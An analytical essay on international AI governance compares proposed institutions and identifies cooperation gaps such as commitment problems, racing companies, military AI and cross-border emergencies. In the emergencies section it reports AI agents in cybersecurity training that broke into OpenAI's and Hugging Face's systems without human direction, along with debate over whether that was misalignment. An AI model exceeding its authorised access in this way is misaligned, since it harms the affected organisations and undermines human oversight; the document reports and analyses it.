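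A collaborative that does safety research would have advanced models to study, which would solve one of the research project's main difficulties. But safety researchers learn how to break a model's safeguards and bring out its hidden abilities, and a collaborative that exists to reach as many members as possible could spread that dangerous knowledge. Ho and colleagues themselves warn that systems capable of protecting people from dangerous AI may be exceptionally open to misuse. If each member had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the research in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent with ten members and 64 percent with fifty. The collaborative could keep the research in a closed unit and offer members only an online service, but members who paid for the research would probably want to see it.

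Pairing a commission with a research project, which Ho and colleagues call obvious, also has drawbacks. A commission that pays for research will later have to judge its own projects, and may be reluctant to call them failures. The IPCC avoids this by assessing research that others have done. The two institutions also need different members. A commission gains acceptance by including many countries, but a research project has to be small because companies will show their best models only to a few people.

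| Pair | Effect | Safest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and benefit-sharing | Complements | Separate inspector and supplier, with access conditional on certification |
| Scientific commission and monitoring | Complements if separate, in conflict if merged | Scientists report, and another body makes and enforces rules |
| Scientific commission and safety research | Partly substitutes, since both reduce scientific uncertainty | The commission identifies gaps, and others fund and do the research |
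| Benefit-sharing and safety research | Helps researchers get models but may spread dangerous capabilities | A closed research unit and restricted online access |
| Safety research and monitoring | Complements when the research improves verification | A joint programme on methods that all sides can examine |
| Scientific commission and benefit-sharing | Weak complements | The commission reports where access would help most |

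### One body or several?

Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* compares the central structure that some people want to "an international traffic cop" for the many competing efforts. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference wants the UN at the centre. Its expert group, which included Chinese technology companies and academics from several countries, complained in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) that fragmented rules and zero-sum competition were weakening the response to shared risks.

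Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, the environment and other subjects. One argument for a central body is that separate institutions can undermine each other. For example, the ozone treaty encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. No organization had authority over both the ozone layer and the climate, and governments took almost three decades to agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons.

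Attending one body also costs less than attending several. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 met at Évian, the UN held its dialogue in Geneva and the International Telecommunication Union held its own summit. A large foreign ministry can send experts to every meeting, but a small ministry or a civil society group may have to choose which to attend.

The strongest objections to a central AI body are that it could be slow and that its failure could hinder later efforts. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38 percent cut among 125 parties. The later talks also covered more subjects, so the number of parties alone does not explain the delay, but a central AI body would also have many members and cover many subjects. Cihon and colleagues add that if a flagship institution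 failed publicly, governments might lose faith in better proposals that came later. If it survived without achieving anything, it could hinder the creation of a replacement.

Industry influence is a danger whether there is one central body or several. Lobbying a single body is easier than lobbying many, but the largest companies and countries have the resources to lobby them all, which their critics often lack.

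Having several bodies also lets governments forum shop, or take an issue wherever they expect the best result. This can save a blocked proposal but also weaken it. After the United States blocked a Canadian and French plan for an international AI panel at the G7 in 2019, its supporters moved negotiations to the OECD, which led to the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. But according to the Carnegie Endowment, the partnership never gained the authority its founders hoped for, partly because members had to endorse the OECD's principles.

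A calculation shows why the choice should depend on the tasks. Suppose governments have a 70 percent chance of agreeing on each of five issues, independently of the others. If they negotiate separately, they can expect 3.5 agreements on average but have only a 17 percent chance of getting all five. If one body instead requires agreement on everything, and trading concessions raises the chance on each issue to 90 percent, the whole package has a 59 percent chance of success and the expected number of agreements is about three. Separate talks are better if each agreement is useful by itself, while the package is better if the agreements work only together. Of the four proposed institutions, only monitoring and benefit-sharing clearly depend on each other in this way, and only when access is a reward for restraint. This supports Dalton's preference for separate regimes in most cases.

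Separate regimes can still work against each other. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen international AI bodies and agreements. The score rises with emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and falls with emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO, which China founded, scored +2, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and the network of AI safety institutes −1. Bodies that required members to share certain values tended to emphasize rights and safety, while those open to every state were more willing to put development first.

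The scores are rough, and Guey and colleagues based WAICO's on its stated aims, before governments signed its founding agreement in July. Even so, the pattern suggests that a bargain offering access in return for safety would be difficult to arrange through existing institutions, which tend to focus on one or the other. The groups most concerned with safety have few members, and the organization offering access to everyone sets no conditions.

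Cihon and colleagues suggested in 2020 that researchers should watch whether AI institutions contradict one another, and whether they coordinate and fill gaps without a central body directing them. By 2026 the two main scientific reports had begun to divide up their subjects, but no institution had filled the gap in monitoring frontier AI. More meetings between the institutions would help reduce duplication, but governments and suppliers would still have the same reasons to avoid stricter rules.

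### Science, rules or a small club first?

Those who would start with a scientific body think uncertainty about the state of the world is the most pressing problem. Morse and colleagues proposed their UN panel so that countries would share an understanding of AI's capabilities and risks, and Ho and colleagues call expert consensus a promising first step. Klein and Patrick also put a scientific body first, partly because they expected its relatively technical work to be easier to agree on than standards or access. They were right that a scientific body would come quickly, but the American vote against the UN panel's members showed that the panel was political too.

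*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives this order some historical support. It attributes states' acceptance of intrusive nuclear inspections to a strong shared belief in the danger. But that belief came largely from Hiroshima and the arms race that followed, and a report on AI may be much less persuasive. Scientific disagreement is probably not the only obstacle to restraint, so governments that wait for scientific consensus may still fail to agree on limits once they have it.

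Those who would start with rules are most worried about the race towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective later, even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly rejects a plan that would only prepare for a later halt, because its drafters doubt the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

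This is a good reply to anyone who would postpone all rules until the science is settled. It leaves open how to persuade a government that expects to win the race, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. Governments could more easily start with rules on misuse, because they could require companies to test for a few dangerous capabilities without first agreeing on the risk of extinction.

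Supporters of a small club are mainly concerned with how many countries must agree and how much their aims differ. A few similar governments can agree faster, demand more of each other and invite others later. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, began with the G7 in 1989, and its recommendations have since spread to most of the world. Klein and Patrick suggest that market democracies could treat UN rules for AI as a minimum and develop stricter ones among themselves, but warn that rival groups such as the BRICS countries could do the same.

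Belfield's club is also meant to keep frontier AI out of countries where it might be unsafe or insecure. He would run a pilot project with allies, expand it, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. This order could make those agreements harder to reach. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that states' incentives to join may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. A larger lead could make the allies more confident of winning a race and less interested in restraint, while China would have more reason to fear them. Talks with China would need to start before the allied project was far ahead, even if the allies finished their own rules first.

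Governments built the nuclear institutions over several decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957, the Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. Separate agreements let governments act on one problem before they could solve the next. AI may change too quickly for governments to wait that long between steps, but they can fund scientific assessments, test verification methods and negotiate limited rules on misuse at the same time, because none of these depends on finishing the others.

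### What the packages cover

The table compares the main packages on the five issues. "Yes" means that a package includes an institution aimed directly at the issue. "Partly" means that the package would help only indirectly or would leave out some of the countries that matter. The entries are judgements about coverage, not about whether governments would agree or the institutions would succeed. Only the proposal by Scher and colleagues aims directly at stopping the competition over frontier capability everywhere, and it has the least political support. Dalton's approach has no row because it is a way of choosing regimes rather than a package, and its main example, armed conflict, is not one of the five issues.

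| Package | Frontier competition | Incompatible national rules | Unequal access | Under-supplied safety research | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' four institutions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carnegie Endowment's regime complex | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| UN advisory body's 2024 recommendations | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Roberts and co-authors' stronger existing bodies | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
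| Belfield's four institutions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| *The Open-Weight Paradox*'s single body | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Forethought's 2026 joint project | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Scher and colleagues' prohibition | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| WAICO | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |

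## Which cooperation problems do none of the four institutions address?

Institutions can cover an issue without removing the reason states fail to cooperate on it, so this section counts a cooperation problem as unaddressed if it would remain even with all four proposed institutions working as designed. In that case, the scientific commission would report accurately and on time, and the standards and monitoring organization would write sensible rules and notice when a state breaks them. The benefit-sharing collaborative would give its members useful AI, and the joint safety research project would publish methods that developers can apply.

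This test favors the four bodies. A shortage of research money does not count as a gap, and neither does slow standard-setting, because a faster organization would solve it. Five problems might remain: a leading state's inability to promise restraint, doubts about rivals' intentions, competition between companies, military use, and cross-border emergencies.

### Kinds of institution outside the four

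*International AI Institutions* sorts proposals into seven models. The table below matches these models with the four institutions to show possible gaps. The matches are judgements, since some proposals fit more than one model.

| Model | Closest of the four | What the four leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Scientific commission | Little |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Standards and monitoring organization, in part | A forum where governments negotiate their response to the risks |
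| Coordination of policy and regulation | Standards and monitoring organization | Little |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Standards and monitoring organization, in part | Bans, and penalties for breaking them |
| Stabilization and emergency response | None | Early warning, a joint response, and ways to prevent accidental conflict |
| International joint research | Joint safety research project | A monopoly on the most hazardous research |
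| Distribution of benefits and access | Benefit-sharing collaborative | Little |

The four institutions only partly address enforcement. The body that Ho and colleagues propose is classed under enforcement because it might monitor compliance, but member states would have to impose any penalties themselves. None of the four addresses emergency response. Maas and Villalobos found many proposals for enforcement but name only two for emergency response. One is an observatory to help governments prepare for new technologies. The other is a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body that watches for threats to the world's financial system.

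A list of models can help identify a missing kind of institution, but not a problem that nobody has proposed an institution to address. The most serious of the five gaps may be such a problem.

### When a lead could become decisive

Rational design theory assumes that states value future cooperation enough to keep their promises today. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows why even patient states may break their promises. He imagines two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation deters neither of them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim would be dead.

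A change in the balance of power can have a similar effect without a surprise attack. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger. It would like to promise not to exploit its strength, but once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more, and nobody will be able to hold it to the promise. The weaker state may therefore fight while it still has a chance. Fearon stresses that it may do so even if it expects no attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later.

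*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. If a war would destroy a share *L* of what they are fighting over, very patient states fight when one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *L*/(1 − *L*). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth, and no shift can exceed it if war would destroy half or more.

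Suppose a leader and a laggard in AI dispute something worth 1 a year. Each would have an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the value. Next year, the leader's AI will raise the leader's chance of winning to 90 percent. If the laggard fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year. If it waits, the leader can give it everything this year, but from next year the leader could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by fighting and will accept no less. The laggard would then get at most 0.28 a year.

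| Laggard's choice | This year | Each later year | Total value with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Wait | At most 1 | At most 0.28 | At most 3.52 |
| Permanent equal division, if anyone could enforce it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Both states would prefer the equal division to war, but the leader cannot commit to it. More patience would not help, although it sustains cooperation in the shopkeepers' game. The laggard waits only if its discount factor is below about 0.83, because a more patient state gives more weight to the bad years ahead.

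Neither state in this example lacks information, so most of what the four institutions offer would not help. Inspectors could confirm that the leader has kept every rule so far, but the laggard is worried about what the leader will do later. An accurate scientific report might even make things worse by convincing the laggard that the shift is coming. Safety research would make the leader's systems more reliable, and perhaps more useful against a rival.

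The benefit-sharing collaborative comes closest, if it takes the form of the neutral coalition that Ho and colleagues suggest. If the coalition held the leader's chance of winning to 70 percent instead of 90, waiting would be worth up to 4.96 to the laggard, so it would not fight. But the coalition would need models close to the frontier and a willingness to use them on the weaker side's behalf, and a collaborative that bought access from the leader's own companies would have neither.

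The leader might choose to limit its own strength. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by transferring some of the sources of its power, because this may save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example. But Powell's analysis suggests that two states can usually keep bargaining only if each concession shifts power slightly, not if a single concession shifts it suddenly, as surrendering a mountain pass might. Selling a rival somewhat better chips each year resembles the small concessions, while handing over a model that can disable its new owner's enemies would be more like surrendering the pass.

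How much this matters for AI depends on whether a lead could become decisive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state develops it. The calculation also gives a reason to doubt this, because a nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what the two sides were fighting over. Fear of one should therefore deter even a state that expects to fall behind. But sabotaging a data centre would do much less damage than a nuclear war, and a state desperate to catch up might bet that the leader would not escalate. The commitment problem therefore makes sabotage more likely than open war.

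### What would a rival do with its lead?

The laggard in the example knows what the leader wants, but real governments often don't know what their opponents want, and asking rarely helps. Fearon explains that if a state demands less of opponents that sound determined, every opponent will try to sound determined, so the state learns nothing from what they say. On 18 July 1914, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had reason to give them even if it was bluffing.

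A state may also be unable to prove how strong it is. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army could fight, and they would have preferred a compromise to war. But Russia would not have believed them if they had simply announced their strength, and explaining their war plan would have made it less likely to work. A government with a secret AI capability would have the same difficulty, since demonstrating the capability could help a rival copy or counter it.

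Governments' statements about AI are therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a decisive lead. A scientific commission does not study governments' motives. A standards and monitoring organization comes closer to addressing this problem, because a government's willingness to accept intrusive inspections is some evidence of its present plans. But that willingness cannot show what the same government, or its successor, would want after a breakthrough that made inspectors irrelevant.

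Better knowledge of a rival's aims may not bring peace either. Powell observes that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. In the AI race, a government that learned its rival wanted security could relax, but one that learned its rival wanted dominance would have a stronger reason to race. An institution that removed all uncertainty about rivals' aims would therefore prevent only conflicts that begin with a misunderstanding.

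### Companies that cannot slow down alone

States are the main members of the proposed institutions, but companies set the pace of frontier AI. Several leading companies might prefer a slower race, but any one that slowed down alone could lose customers and investors. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

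Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to slow down together. Three other chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, publicly supported him the same day. On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying users. They argue that rivals break antitrust law and give customers less for their money by agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would require.

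The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between companies to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their allegation is unproven, and chief executives who praise a slowdown in public have not necessarily agreed to carry one out. But the suit exposes a legal obstacle to cooperation between companies. Antitrust law treats many promises of restraint between competitors as a conspiracy against their customers, whereas two governments can lawfully make such promises to each other. This treatment is usually justified, because companies that agree to produce less tend to do so to charge more.

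Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

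A standards and monitoring organization would help with part of the problem. If every national regulator enforced the same safety test, no company would lose business to a rival that skipped it. But companies would still race to pass the test first, and would spend as little as they could on dangers it did not cover. The other three bodies would treat companies mainly as sources of expertise and models. None of the four would address competition over pace, and most of the power to do so belongs to the companies' own governments.

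### Military AI

The four institutions would mostly exclude military AI. The UN's scientific panel is not allowed to assess it, and the certification plan by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian systems. A laboratory modelled on CERN would do no military work. These exclusions make the institutions easier to create, since few governments would let foreign experts examine their weapons. But all four could succeed and still leave military competition over AI unrestrained.

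Military use of AI involves an enforcement problem that monitoring can do little to ease. Each side may want people to approve every attack but fear that the other's weapons will react faster without it. An inspector can count drones, but two that look identical may differ in software that lets one choose its own targets. An army could install that software after the inspector left.

Accidents are a separate danger. If one country's autonomous ship rams another's, neither government may know at first whether an officer ordered it. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would reduce this uncertainty. States could mark autonomous weapons, keep them out of certain areas and limit the use of AI in nuclear operations. The proposal follows the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted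 rules to stop their warships from provoking each other. Neither side gains from an accidental war, so such rules mostly solve a coordination problem and need little enforcement.

Limits on the weapons themselves would be harder to agree on. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has proposed an international agency whose main red line would be the weaponization of AI, including lethal weapons without meaningful human control. Robert Whitfield, whose proposal Maas and Villalobos also review, would create an authority to inspect military AI. Dalton's separate regime for armed conflict is another such proposal. Of the four institutions, the collaborative comes closest to addressing this problem, because Ho and colleagues suggest that states might accept limits on military AI in return for access, though a great power with its own frontier developers would hardly need that access.

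### Emergencies that cross borders

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a person directing the individual steps. In its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's scientific panel notes that such failures can cross national borders and that no single country or organization sees enough incidents to recognize every new pattern. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), suggests that AI safety may now concern the shared security of states as well as how companies govern themselves.

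An emergency creates two cooperation problems, the first of which is sharing warnings. If ten countries each see two similar failures in a year, each may dismiss them as bad luck, while anyone who saw all twenty would investigate. Yet a company that reports a failure may lose customers, and a government that reports one may reveal a weakness to its rivals. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident for two days, and did so only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months of the accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

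The other problem is stopping the harm. If agents were running on computers in six countries and only five countries shut the computers down, the agents could carry on in the sixth. Success therefore depends on the country with the weakest response, as it did in eradicating smallpox, but governments might have hours instead of years. They would need to know in advance whom to call, who could order a shutdown and who would help a country that lacked the skills to carry one out.

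None of the four institutions would coordinate the response to an emergency. The scientific commission would be useful mainly afterward. The UN panel published its brief quickly by the standards of science, but far too slowly to guide a response. Its members reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks, and made no recommendations. A standards and monitoring organization could help with warning by requiring states to report incidents.

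Two possible models are the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency and Interpol's red notice, a request to police around the world to locate a wanted person. One proposal would use similar notices for dangerous AI systems and let developers contest them before an arbitration board. Maas and Villalobos warn that countermeasures against a misaligned system already in use could be very hard to coordinate or come too late. That is a good reason to put prevention first, but emergency contacts should still be arranged in advance.

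### What would halts, hotlines and threats add?

A treaty that halts the most advanced AI development would remove the need for the leader to promise restraint after winning, which none of the four institutions can do. If nobody's AI improves, nobody gains a decisive lead. PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed an international agency that would have to approve any training run above a certain size. Other authors would give an agency the authority to intercept unlawful projects, or back it in extreme cases with force authorized by the UN Security Council. As permanent members of the Council, the United States and China could each veto the use of force, so the threat would not restrain them.

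In the example of the leader and the laggard, a one-year delay in the leader's jump to a 90 percent chance of winning would only postpone the crisis, because the laggard would face the same choice a year later. A gradual rise would be much safer. If the leader's chance rose by 10 percentage points a year for four years, the leader would have time to compensate the laggard, for whom waiting could be worth up to about 5.3 at the start, compared with 4 for fighting. The laggard would also do better by waiting in each later year. If a halt ended suddenly, with years of unused ideas ready to apply, it could cause the kind of jump it was meant to prevent.

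Under a halt, inspectors would have to discover a secret restart before it changed the balance too far. In the example, the laggard fights only if it expects the leader's chance of winning to rise above about 83 percent within the year. A halt would therefore need faster and more certain detection than an ordinary safety standard, and it would still have to overcome the deadlock if the leader expects to win. A halt would also do little about AI systems that armies and companies already have.

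Direct channels are easier to create, as the United States and China showed in September 2026 with their AI dialogue and incident channel. The two governments described these in nearly identical terms, except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Wu reports that Trump and Xi also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They planned to meet twice more that year, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

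Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency occurs. According to Fearon's analysis, talking conveys little information when a government gains by misleading its opponent, but it should help when both sides fear the same accident. He also thinks that two states in a stag hunt should be able to solve it simply by communicating. A hotline between the two capitals therefore suits military accidents and some cross-border emergencies. It cannot make a promise of future restraint believable, and it does not warn anyone else.

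Deterrence proposals assume that states will not trust each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If sabotage is easy and reliable, a lagging state can stop the shift in power without a war, and a leading state that knows this has less reason to attempt a breakthrough.

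This arrangement addresses the commitment problem more directly than inspections do, but it requires a good deal of luck. Rivals must notice the project in time and roughly agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. The leader must also see an attack on its data centres as a limited response rather than the start of a war. Each government would have reason to hide and protect its projects, which would make sabotage less reliable and a rushed attack more tempting.

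Deterrence can also become too expensive to maintain. Powell notes that states may fight if arming forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose two equal states split a prize worth 1 a year and each spends 0.15 a year deterring the other, which leaves each with 0.35. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize but free the winner from further spending, each state would have an even chance of winning 0.8 a year, for an expected 0.4. A treaty that cut each state's deterrence spending to 0.05 would leave each with 0.45 and make peace the better choice, so deterrence and arms control can support each other.

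### Does every gap need an institution?

Other arrangements may cover the problems that the four institutions leave out. Maas and Villalobos list five approaches to governing AI internationally, and three of them require no new institution. Governments can regulate at home and rely on those rules' effects abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt organizations they already have.

Domestic law is best suited to address racing between companies. The US government could impose the same limits on all its developers, or grant the waiver that Amodei requested, without consulting another country. Its refusal so far is a political choice, not the result of a missing international body. An international agreement is necessary only if foreign companies would take the business that domestic ones gave up.

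Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a similar argument about emergencies. They think the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. The agents had a fixed goal, weak rules and few legitimate ways to reach the goal, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route. In their view, treating the agents as if they had motives shifts the blame from the company to its product. Liability for corporate misbehaviour would give governments enough reason to act without relying on disputed forecasts of catastrophe.

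Tucker and colleagues disagree with the UN panel less than it seems, because the panel also names neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, though it considers the agents' behaviour the graver concern. Tucker and colleagues are right that a company's choices led to the incident, and a court can punish careless choices without deciding whether an AI agent has goals. Making developers pay for such damage would probably prevent many smaller incidents.

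Liability works less well for very large losses, as the panel points out. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is $100 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Victims abroad may also struggle to sue. And a judgment years later is no substitute for warning a hospital in another country to disconnect its computers immediately.

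Existing arms control and informal diplomacy can address part of the military problem. The laws of war already apply to armies that use AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, without a treaty or inspectors, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is useful because both countries would suffer from a machine's mistake, but neither can verify that the other is honouring it.

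| Gap | What could help without a new institution | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment under shifting power | Voluntary limits by the leader, and nuclear deterrence | No way to enforce the leader's promise once it has won |
| Uncertainty about intentions | Regular talks, and costly steps that show restraint | Aims that change with a new government or a breakthrough |
| Racing companies | National regulation, or an antitrust waiver | Competition from companies abroad |
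| Military use | The laws of war and agreements on incidents | Software limits that nobody can verify |
| Cross-border emergencies | Liability law and cooperation between national agencies | A rapid joint response, and help for countries without expertise |

Emergency response is the gap that a new institution could most plausibly fill. Nearly every government would gain from early warnings and could join a warning scheme without giving up a lead in AI. A small office would be enough to start with, and an existing organization could host it. The office would keep contacts up to date, receive reports in confidence and run exercises.

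Once one state has a decisive lead, institutions may be unable to solve the commitment problem. The gunslingers in Fearon's example need a sheriff to enforce a peace between them, and no international body could enforce an agreement against a state strong enough to ignore it. Institutions have more influence earlier, while the leader still needs other countries' chips, markets or consent and can accept limits that would be hard to reverse.
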